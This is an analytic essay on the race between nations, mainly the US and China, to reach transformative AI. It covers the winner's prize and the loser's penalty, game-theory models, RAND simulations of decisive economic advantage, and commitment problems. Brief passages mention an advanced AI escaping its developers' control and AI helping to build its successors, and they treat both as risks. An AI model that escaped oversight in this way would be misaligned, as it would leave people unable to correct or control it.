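# The race between nations to reach transformative AI first: what the winner gains, what the others lose, and how it differs from patent races and arms races

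## What it means to race for a milestone

States, above all the United States and China, are often described as racing to be the first to develop transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change their standing towards one another. On this view, the country that gets there first gains something large and perhaps permanent, and the others lose by it, including those that never tried. When reporters asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Days earlier, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump was talking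 about what the winner gets and Bessent about what the loser suffers, and either claim could be true without the other.

Both men left open what there is to win. It is usually called transformative AI (TAI), a term scholars have used in very different ways. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper that models two states competing over AI, defines it broadly as "a technological breakthrough that results in a qualitative shift in the strategic context". Artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually a system that matches people at most mental work) and superintelligence (one that surpasses them in every field) are defined by what a machine can do, whereas TAI is defined by how the machine affects states. Either could therefore bring TAI about, and so might a narrower system with large enough military or economic effects. Because TAI is defined by its effects, nobody can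 name in advance a test score that would mark its arrival.

A milestone race is a contest in which a large payoff depends on who first crosses a threshold of knowledge or capability. In Stafford and Trager's version, each state's knowledge is a chain of discoveries, each building directly on the one before. In any period, a state that pays for research may or may not add a discovery. One discovery in the chain is TAI, but neither state knows which until one of them reaches it. They know only that if the leading state has not yet found TAI, its next discovery has a fixed chance, say 10 percent, of being TAI. That chance is still 10 percent after thirty discoveries that were not TAI, so neither state ever learns that it is close. The race ends when one state reaches TAI. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

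Such a threshold is less certain in the real world than in the model. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of AI companies expect superintelligence within three to five years, on the assumption that performance will keep rising predictably with larger models, more data and more computing power. Segal thinks superintelligence "is not a given".

The prize, V, is what a state gains by reaching the milestone first. The penalty, L, is what a state loses when another gets there first, whether or not the losing state raced. The stakes, V + L, are the whole difference between winning and losing. Neither V nor L includes the ordinary returns on AI research, which come along the way in fields from defence to education. A government could have excellent reasons to fund AI for those returns and still have no reason to care who reaches the milestone first.

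During the race, the leader is the state in front, the laggard is the state behind, and the gap is the distance between them in knowledge or capability. In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries. In their model, the laggard can't find TAI until it has made all the discoveries that separate it from the leader, because the leader has already made them without finding TAI. They also assume that whoever arrives first, even by a single period, wins the entire prize, and that a coin toss decides a tie. Winning by three months would therefore be worth as much as winning by ten years. This is a strong assumption, and much of the disagreement about the race is over whether it is even roughly true.

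### Putting a value on the chance of winning

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its chance. Suppose that somebody is certain to reach TAI, that the prize is 100 and the penalty 50, and that a state has a 40 percent chance of being first. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50, or 10. Now suppose that an extra research programme would lift the chance to 50 percent. The expected value rises to 25, so the programme is worth 15, and 15 is ten percentage points of the stakes, 150. In symbols, if p is the chance of being first,

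pV − (1 − p)L = p(V + L) − L,

so that any rise in p pays off at the rate of V + L. A finance minister who looked only at the prize would value the programme at 10 and refuse to spend 12 on it, while one who also counted the penalty would spend the 12 gladly. Even if V were zero the programme would still be worth 5. A government can have a reason to hurry towards something it does not want, provided it expects to suffer when somebody else gets it.

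Most decision-makers also value a benefit less the later it arrives. Economists express this with a discount factor. At a factor of 0.95 a year, a benefit of 100 counts as 95 today if it arrives next year and about 60 if it arrives in ten years. A lead in the race brings its benefits over time, so the prize V and the penalty L are discounted totals of what the winner gains and the loser loses. At 0.95 per period, a benefit of 1 in every later period forever totals 19. If the winner's advantage lasted only five periods, the total would be about 4.3, so how long a lead lasts matters at least as much as how much it brings in at the start. In one worked example, Stafford and Trager give the winner 1 per period and take 4 from the loser, which makes the prize 19, the penalty 76 and the stakes 95. They chose these numbers to illustrate a point about bargaining and did not estimate them, but the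 example shows what a race driven mostly by the penalty would look like.

The arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, and so is the date of any disaster along the way. Both can be described with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a catastrophe with a hazard rate of 1 percent a month. The probability over a year is about 11 percent, slightly less than the sum of 12 percent, because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it has not happened already.

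The same arithmetic applies to arrival. If a leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being TAI, the hazard of arrival is 4 percent per period and the average wait is 25 periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, a prize of 100 on arrival is worth about 43 today. Doubling the hazard to 8 percent raises that to about 60. This calculation includes no rival. Even a state alone in the world would gain from going faster, because it would have the benefits sooner, so this part of a government's haste is not due to the race.

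### When each side's best choice depends on the other

The discussion so far assumes that some state reaches transformative AI. If both states hold back and neither reaches it, no one wins the prize or suffers the penalty. Once that outcome is possible, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, deals with such situations.

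The central idea of game theory is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If company is worth 2 points and being at your favourite shop is worth 1, then when you are both at your friend's favourite, you have 2 points and your friend has 3. You would drop to 1 by leaving for your own favourite, and your friend would lose even more by leaving, so this is an equilibrium. Meeting at your favourite is an equilibrium for the same reason. Sitting alone at your separate favourites is not, because either of you could go from 1 point to 2 by joining the other. Roussel and colleagues point out that the theory identifies which outcomes are stable but doesn't predict which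 one the friends will end up in.

Each state can either restrain its programme or race. The numbers below are payoffs to one state, and the other state faces the same ones.

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 1 |
| Race (coordination game) | 3 | 1 |

Under the payoffs in the middle row, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 4 each from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither state can rely on the other's promise of restraint unless something else, such as a threat of later punishment, changes the payoffs.

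In the bottom row, only the payoff for racing against a restrained rival changes, from 5 to 3. That is less than the 4 a state gets by joining in the restraint, but racing is still the better response to a rival that races. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the states reach depends on whether they trust each other. A smaller prize or a greater danger in racing could lower the payoff this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that as states come to expect more harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, mutual restraint can become an equilibrium, and eventually the only one.

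An observer who sees two governments racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of both. In a less hopeful case, a state is so confident of winning, or values V so highly, that it would rather race than have both sides hold back. That state faces no dilemma, and the two sides have no shared interest in holding back for a treaty to protect.

### Who the players are

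Most of the models have two players, the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues defend this by noting that few places have the necessary computing power and talent. Segal's figures support them. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in GPU clusters, the linked processors that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent.

Governments do little of the research themselves, at least in America. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Stafford and Trager therefore count a firm's research as its country's whenever the government has better access to the technology than other states do, for example through export controls or informal pressure. They note that government and the technology sector are already closely tied in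 China, but the condition looks less secure in America. Segal recounts how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. If relations can get that bad, an American firm could cross the threshold first without the American government collecting V.

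Treating a country as one player also hides competition within it. In Gan's model, three AI companies compete for commercial leadership, and there is no foreign state. They finish the last stage of development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common limit on how much computing power each may put into research. The 18 months is an assumption from an outside scenario, and Gan fitted the model's parameters to it, so the 69-month estimate is only as reliable as that scenario. Still, an analyst who modelled the three companies as a single "United States" would be inclined to blame China for haste caused by competition between the companies.

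A country also doesn't have a single set of preferences to put in a payoff table. The day before Trump's remark, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Superville and Tang also report that the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives wanted a slower pace, and that David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the executives they were free to slow down on their own. Yet Anthropic has also argued in terms of a national race, holding that democracies must lead in developing AI.

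The two-player game leaves out every other country. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states would all be exposed to L, and Segal thinks such middle powers may never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. But a penalty gives a state a reason to race only if racing would change its chance of being first, and for most of these countries it hardly would. The same condition applies to the two leaders. In the earlier example, the research programme was worth 15 because it raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points. If it had raised the chance by only one point, it would have been worth 1.5, even with the same stakes. Whether the race gives a state good reason to hurry therefore depends on the size of the prize, the size of the penalty, and how much the state's own effort changes its chance of being first.

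## What the first state to arrive would gain, and whether its lead would last

The value of the prize, V, depends on what the winner does with its better technology and on whether its lead fades, lasts or grows. Suppose being first is worth 1 in the first year. At the earlier discount factor of 0.95, an advantage that never fades is worth 19 in total, one that halves every five years is worth about 5.5, and one that grows by 3 percent a year is worth about 44. If the advantage grows by more than roughly 5 percent a year, the sum has no limit. Two analysts who agree on everything AI will be able to do could still disagree about V by a factor of eight, because one expects leads to fade and the other expects them to compound.

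### Where the prize comes from

The most direct gain is in AI research. The leader's laboratories use their best system to help build the next one. That system arrives sooner, and because it is a better researcher, the one after it arrives sooner still. A rival with weaker systems gets less help from them, so the gap widens even if both sides spend the same. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out his equation for the rate of improvement, which is the effort going into improving a system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). An AI that does research adds to the effort, but discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out, and progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than difficulty. Runaway acceleration of this kind is called an intelligence explosion.

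Economic growth is a slower source of advantage. A country whose AI does more of the work produces more per person. It can spend part of the extra income on chips and data centres, run more AI on them, and use what it learns to improve the next systems. Its lead can grow this way without a dramatic invention, as long as it reinvests and the laggard can't match it.

AI could also bring military power. People who expect AI to give a decisive advantage think that advanced systems will design new weapons and mount cyberattacks that leave a rival unable to retaliate, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Others worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects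 a weaker state. But a state that has used AI to design a weapon must still build it in quantity and get it to its armed forces, which takes a long time, and the rival may find a counter first.

The leader also gains if foreign companies and governments come to depend on its models and chips, because changing supplier becomes expensive for them and the leader can set terms. Segal warns that AI firms could set technical and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. This power would belong first to the firms rather than the state. It would last only until a good substitute was available, and a competitor six months behind might sell one.

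*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), groups AI's effects on states under three headings: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and the ability to understand a changing situation and adapt to it. The gains described above correspond roughly to the first two. The third is easy to overlook, but a government that adapts badly could waste the other two. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power through AGI, and does not treat dominance as automatic. A state could lose power by arriving first. For example, if it showed that it could cut off its customers, they would have a reason to look for another supplier.

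### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The largest proposed prize is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term but have much the same thing in mind. Dario Amodei, for instance, has written of "robust military superiority".

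Bostrom's argument depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, and on how long the next project takes to arrive. He distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days. If the leader were three to six months ahead, a fast takeoff would be over before the rival could respond, and a moderate one might be, but in a slow one the rival would have nearly equal systems throughout. *The polarity problem* applies the same comparison to contests between AI systems themselves: if the first system gains power quickly relative to the lag before the next, it can stop the others from ever becoming a threat.

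The argument also depends on secrecy. A takeoff of a few months gives the leader no lasting advantage if a rival can steal the finished system at the end of it, and some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A very fast takeoff leaves little time for theft, but in a slower one the leader would need good security for years.

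Even a large and well-guarded lead might not bring domination. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Unlike Iraq in that war, however, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner says the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, but this is much harder to establish than superiority in a tank battle. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

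Mateusz questions whether overwhelming strength always gets a state what it wants. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it preferred. Mateusz also cites the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. That example is weaker, as Mateusz partly admits, because nobody has much to gain from subduing them. Still, a state could win the race and get something short of domination, such as a stronger hand in negotiations or the ability to win a war with heavy losses. V would then be large but far from total, as it was for the United States during its few years as the only nuclear power.

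### When an economic lead feeds itself

A state might also gain a permanent lead without any single decisive weapon or breakthrough. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asks when that would happen. A state has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can't afford any response that would restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn it into political or military control.

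The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), deployment (z), hardware (h) and capital (k). Technology means how good a bloc's AI and production methods are, and deployment means how much of the economy's work AI does. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero is parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap, y, combines them:

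y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z),

where α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. For a limited period the leader also gets an outside boost in technology, deployment and hardware. Once the boost has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year at these rates:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative λ means that the lead shrinks, because the follower copies, buys or steals what it lacks. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up its owner's AI research, which is the intelligence explosion. The other letters measure how the gaps affect each other. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how much better technology encourages wider use, and μ is how much of a higher income goes into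 more hardware.

With enough hardware, both gaps shrink if λx + λz is negative and

λx·λz > β·ρ.

When both λs are negative, the left side measures how fast leads fade, and the right side measures how strongly they reinforce each other. If the right side is larger, a small lead grows without limit, even though each lead would fade on its own.

Suppose that without feedback, gaps in technology and deployment would each shrink by 20 percent a year, so λx = λz = −0.2, and that capital adjusts quickly. The leader starts with a gap of 0.2 in each, which makes it 49 percent richer than the follower. With weak feedback, β = ρ = 0.1, each gap shrinks at 10 percent a year, and the leader is 16 percent richer after ten years and 6 percent richer after twenty. If feedback is stronger, β = ρ = 0.3, but the follower copies just as well, each gap grows at 10 percent a year, and the leader is three times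 as rich after ten years and nineteen times as rich after twenty.

Scarce hardware slows this process, since a country can't deploy AI without hardware to run it on. But scarcity doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. When hardware is the limit, gaps can grow if β·μ > λx(λh + μ), so the outcome depends on how much of its income the leader reinvests. In the model, capital that adjusts slowly delays this outcome but can't stop a gap that is already growing on its own.

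Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four archetypes, all starting from the same six-month head start.

| Archetype | λx | β | ρ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Quick return towards parity |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A lasting but limited lead |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The lead grows through use and learning |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The lead grows rapidly in every respect |

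The stable gap would grow if hardware were plentiful, because its feedback (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) is well above the drain (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). Only scarce hardware prevents this growth, and even then Sytsma's equations imply that the gap would take about thirty years to halve. At the discount factor used above, an advantage that faded this slowly would be worth about 13, not far from the 19 of a permanent one.

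In the model, the follower never tries harder as it falls further behind, which is a serious weakness. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became faster as the gap widened, some of the growing gaps would shrink instead, and others would level off at a very large size.

### What 4,000 simulated races found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from a range. There were 500 runs for each of eight scenarios, which combined fast or slow capital adjustment with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. If the two blocs started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

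| Head start | Heading back to parity (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

Averaged over all eight combinations, 51 percent of runs reached the 100-fold gap and 21 percent were heading back to parity. In the remaining 28 percent, the leader had a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition but was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how many leads faded. On this evidence, extending a lead from three months to two years would enlarge an advantage that would have lasted anyway, but would rarely make a temporary one last.

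Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that AI was speeding up its own improvement. These runs took an average of about ten years to reach the gap. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 through the development flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI fast enough to start the flywheel soon runs short of hardware.

The range chosen for λx therefore matters more than anything else in the exercise. Sytsma drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 percent of runs, or 2,500, assumed that AI research speeds up further AI research. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in extreme dominance, with one side a hundred times richer. Among the other 1,500 or so, in which technology leads fade when left alone, about 5 percent did. The overall figure of 51 percent is mostly a result of how the range was split around zero,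 and the 5 percent figure is the relevant one for a reader who is sure that technology leads fade.

Many of the other ranges are guesses too, as Sytsma acknowledges. Both β and ρ run from 0 to 1 because there is no precedent to estimate them from. The ranges for the severity of the hardware bottleneck, the size of the head start, and the productivity of an AI worker (between 1 and 16 times a human's) are equally speculative. The ranges for how quickly leads in deployment and hardware fade have better evidence behind them, based on how smartphones spread and how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. Capital's share of income and the rate at which capital wears out come from ordinary economic statistics.

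Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and its building of new hardware. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets through standards, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers. In runs where AI sped up its own research, weak denial averted the 100-fold gap in 3 percent of cases and strong denial in 12 percent, while containment did so in fewer than 1 percent. Strong denial that began earlier averted the gap in about 25 percent of cases. In the other runs, late denial averted it in 30 percent of cases when weak, 68 percent when medium and 93 percent when strong, while containment averted it in 10 to 19 percent.

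Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the intelligence explosion, but without one, force made a very large difference even at a late stage, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. Those percentages also rest on only about 80 runs. A bigger, practical problem is that a country can't deny chips to an economy five times its size unless it controls something that the larger economy can't buy elsewhere or learn to make.

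### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The upper limit for λx comes from a short calculation. AI software has been improving fast enough for a given amount of computing power to go twice as far every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma cites estimates that automating AI research would multiply that rate by between 3 and 6, and takes 4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader and doesn't leak to others:

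λx = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53,

rounded to 0.5. If the half and the quarter were each half as large, the limit would drop to about 0.13, and only 30 percent of the draws would be positive. If automation brought no speed-up at all, the multiplier would be 1 and the formula would give zero.

Anthropic published some evidence on that multiplier in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if that 26 percent took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, the whole would finish only 1.35 times as fast. But the maximum possible speedup rises steeply with the share. At 80 percent it would be five times, which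 is within the range Sytsma considered, and a share that went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months could reach 80 percent before long.

Google DeepMind gave a more sober account in October, saying it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed one recent model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits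 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The October account deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark on the size of the effect, because it alone rested on measurements. But it is also older, and Anthropic's figure multiplied within months that year. The feedback has probably begun, but nobody has shown that it is close to the threefold speed-up at the bottom of the range Sytsma used. A speed-up would also not be enough by itself to widen the gap between countries. λx is positive only if the leader gains more from its AI than the follower does from its own, and none of these figures compares an American laboratory with a Chinese one. If both went twice as fast, progress would double, but neither would gain a self-reinforcing advantage.

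### Invention, diffusion and the missing finishing line

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that spreading a new technology through an economy matters more to a nation's power than inventing it. On this view, the country that first builds a powerful AI may gain less than the country that learns to use it well in its factories, hospitals and offices. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan (2026) similarly says that Chinese policy aims to apply AI as a general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI.

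Sytsma's equations can represent Ding's case, but none of the simulations included it, because in every run the leader's outside boost was in technology, deployment and hardware together. Suppose that, in the earlier example where feedback was strong enough for gaps to grow, the inventor leads by 0.2 in technology but trails by 0.3 in deployment. The country that is better at using AI is then already about 10 percent richer. It also learns more from using AI, and in less than three years it takes the lead in technology as well. After that the feedback works in its favour, and after twenty years it is twice as rich as the inventor. Strong feedback is therefore consistent with Ding's case, because it magnifies whichever advantage is larger at the start, and that may be the advantage in use.

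The best reply to Ding is that AI could spread faster than past general-purpose technologies. Those took decades to spread, partly because people had to reorganise their work around them, and laggards used that time to catch up. Sytsma assumes an AI that can do any job a person can, and such an AI might do much of the reorganising itself. That would hurt the middle powers, which according to Segal are betting on diffusion. The reply is weaker where AI needs physical things. Judging by earlier general-purpose technologies, Ding and Allan Dafoe thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many important weapons, such as drones, which still have to be manufactured.

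Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who report that view in *Against racing to AGI*, also question whether any single milestone would be decisive. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, advocates of racing seem to think that at some level, N, the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, including a rival at level N − 1. But capability may rise so smoothly that no single step matters that much. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 and still have little power over one at level 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the gap, and the leader could reach every level first without ever being far enough ahead to dominate its closest rival.

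If they are right, Stafford and Trager's model is badly wrong for AI in assuming that the first to arrive takes the entire prize, even if it leads by only a single period. V would grow with the leader's margin, so a three-month lead would be worth much less than a ten-year one. The race would also have no end point. RAND's newsletter *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one side can break away only with a breakthrough it can defend, which may not exist. Governments might still hurry in such a race, but their aim would be to stay ahead.

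In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that one side could win even if progress is smooth. If AI made technology advance 10 times faster, a three-year lead would equal about thirty years of progress at the old pace; at 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would. Historically, a thirty-year lead has been enough for one state to dominate another. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's terms, a few months would be enough to separate level 30 from level 15. The leader could protect its position by keeping its innovations to itself. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the argument would fail if leaks also became ten or more times faster, because the follower would catch up before the lead became useful.

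Whether the lead lasts therefore depends on how fast the leader's research advances compared with how fast its secrets leak, so secrecy matters as much as invention. If both become 20 times faster, the leader gains nothing on its rival. If research becomes 20 times faster but leaks only twice as fast, the leader can gain a decisive lead without crossing a threshold. In Sytsma's economic model, gaps also grow without a threshold, provided that the feedback is faster than the leaks.

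Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another objection, which applies even to a leader with an enormous margin. To win everything, a state must be able to use its AI however it likes. But even if it controls the first AGI, a later and more powerful system could still escape control, someone inside the country could misuse the AI, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its use. A leader that wanted to avoid those disasters would have to hold back some of its power, and the part of V it therefore could not collect would be no reason to hurry.

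## What the states that fall behind would lose, and what they could do about it

A state that doubts it would gain much from arriving first may still race because it fears losing. In *The AI danger that matters most*, a Washington Post column by Thiessen (2026), Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril, argues that losing this race could be worse than falling behind in the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. But better AI helps to build the next AI, so Brose thinks a country that falls behind might find it impossible "to ever catch up".

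This claim is about how long the penalty, L, would last, and it assumes something like the intelligence explosion in Sytsma's model. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so it stands to gain commercially from this fear, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The gravest risk for a state that falls behind is coercion. A winner with overwhelming military power could dictate another state's borders, alliances or form of government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The laggard would also lose markets. If foreign AI did the work that its own firms and workers used to do, profits would go abroad and tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. Its hospitals, banks and ministries might come to depend on systems that a foreign supplier could switch off,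 and with less revenue it would struggle to pay for a substitute. Finally, the winner might lose control of its AI, which would harm the laggard too.

A country might not suffer all of these losses. For example, one with a secure nuclear arsenal might be safe from conquest but still lose its software industry. The main risk to a poor country with no software industry might be losing its independence.

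The losers may also gain from the winner's success. New medicines work in countries that did not invent them, and firms everywhere could buy cheap AI services. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that growth could ease conflicts over scarce resources, and that AI could help states monitor arms control agreements. L is the harm to the loser minus these gains, so it could be negative. Suppose the prize is 100, the harm is 50 and the gains are 70. Then L is −20 and the stakes are 80. The research programme that was worth 15 in the earlier example is now worth 8. The state would still prefer to win, but it would also gain if its rival won. If it had no chance of winning, it would want its rival to succeed sooner.

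### Why a promise of good conduct is hard to believe

How much the states that fall behind would lose (L) depends largely on how the winner behaves. It could sell its medicines and AI services on ordinary terms and leave other governments alone, or it could disarm them. Both sides would therefore benefit if the leader could promise good conduct in advance, because the states behind would have less reason to race and the leader could slow down more safely.

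A state that falls behind can't be sure the leader would keep a promise after winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995 to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a peaceful bargain, and Robert Powell later developed the idea.

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each has an even chance of winning today, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 55 for the leader and 45 for the laggard. But if the leader develops transformative AI, its chance of winning a war will rise to 90 percent. It could then expect 80 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 55. The laggard could expect nothing from a war and would have to accept whatever the leader offered. Because the laggard can foresee this, it attacks now,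 while fighting is still worth 40, if an attack would stop the leader's project. War can therefore start even when neither side has made a mistake or is especially aggressive.

Powell's work shows that such bargains fail when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot make up for it with concessions beforehand. In the example, the leader would have to hand over at least 40 before its AI arrived, in a form it couldn't take back.

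If war were more destructive and each side lost 60 by fighting, as nuclear powers might, the laggard could expect −10 from attacking today and would rather wait and get 0. But if it expected waiting to lead to the end of the state, worth −50, it would attack anyway. Nuclear weapons may therefore prevent an attack over trade or influence but not one over survival.

Some American advocates of racing have made a promise of restraint even harder to believe. Dario Amodei has written that democracies could use military superiority in AI to bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

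### Making the penalty smaller

A security guarantee is the most obvious remedy and the one most vulnerable to the commitment problem. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself before gaining a decisive advantage, since international pressure would no longer work afterwards. One possible exception is to build the promise into the AI, with rules that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any successor AI without the same safeguard. Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to restrict itself so tightly. China would also need proof that the AI followed those rules, and today's methods for predicting a model's behaviour in new situations are not good enough to provide it.

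The winner might behave well even if it had not promised to. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state achieve its aims from one that lets it do so while losing almost nothing. Even a dominant United States might find that crushing China would divert resources from its own rapid growth, destroy valuable trade and leave a few Chinese warheads able to reach American cities. That could reassure Beijing somewhat, but Washington might weigh those losses differently under another president, or once the American lead had grown.

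Sharing the economic benefits would deal with another part of L. In a windfall commitment, an AI company promises, before anyone has won, to give away part of any profits above an enormous threshold, such as 1 percent of world output. The expected cost of signing is low because such profits are unlikely. But the money would compensate other countries only for lost markets and taxes, and would not protect them from coercion. A foreign government would also have to trust the winning country's courts to enforce the contract and its legislature not to cancel it.

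Free or cheap access to the leader's AI is not secure if the leader can withdraw it. Data centres in a state that has fallen behind, or copies of the models, are harder to take back, which makes them a more convincing commitment. But they also help that state catch up, so the leader's willingness to share them depends on how far ahead it is.

The commitment problem largely does not apply to safety research, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A leader that published a reliable way to control advanced AI would similarly reduce the danger of an accident for itself and everyone else, though the states behind it would still have to worry about what it did deliberately.

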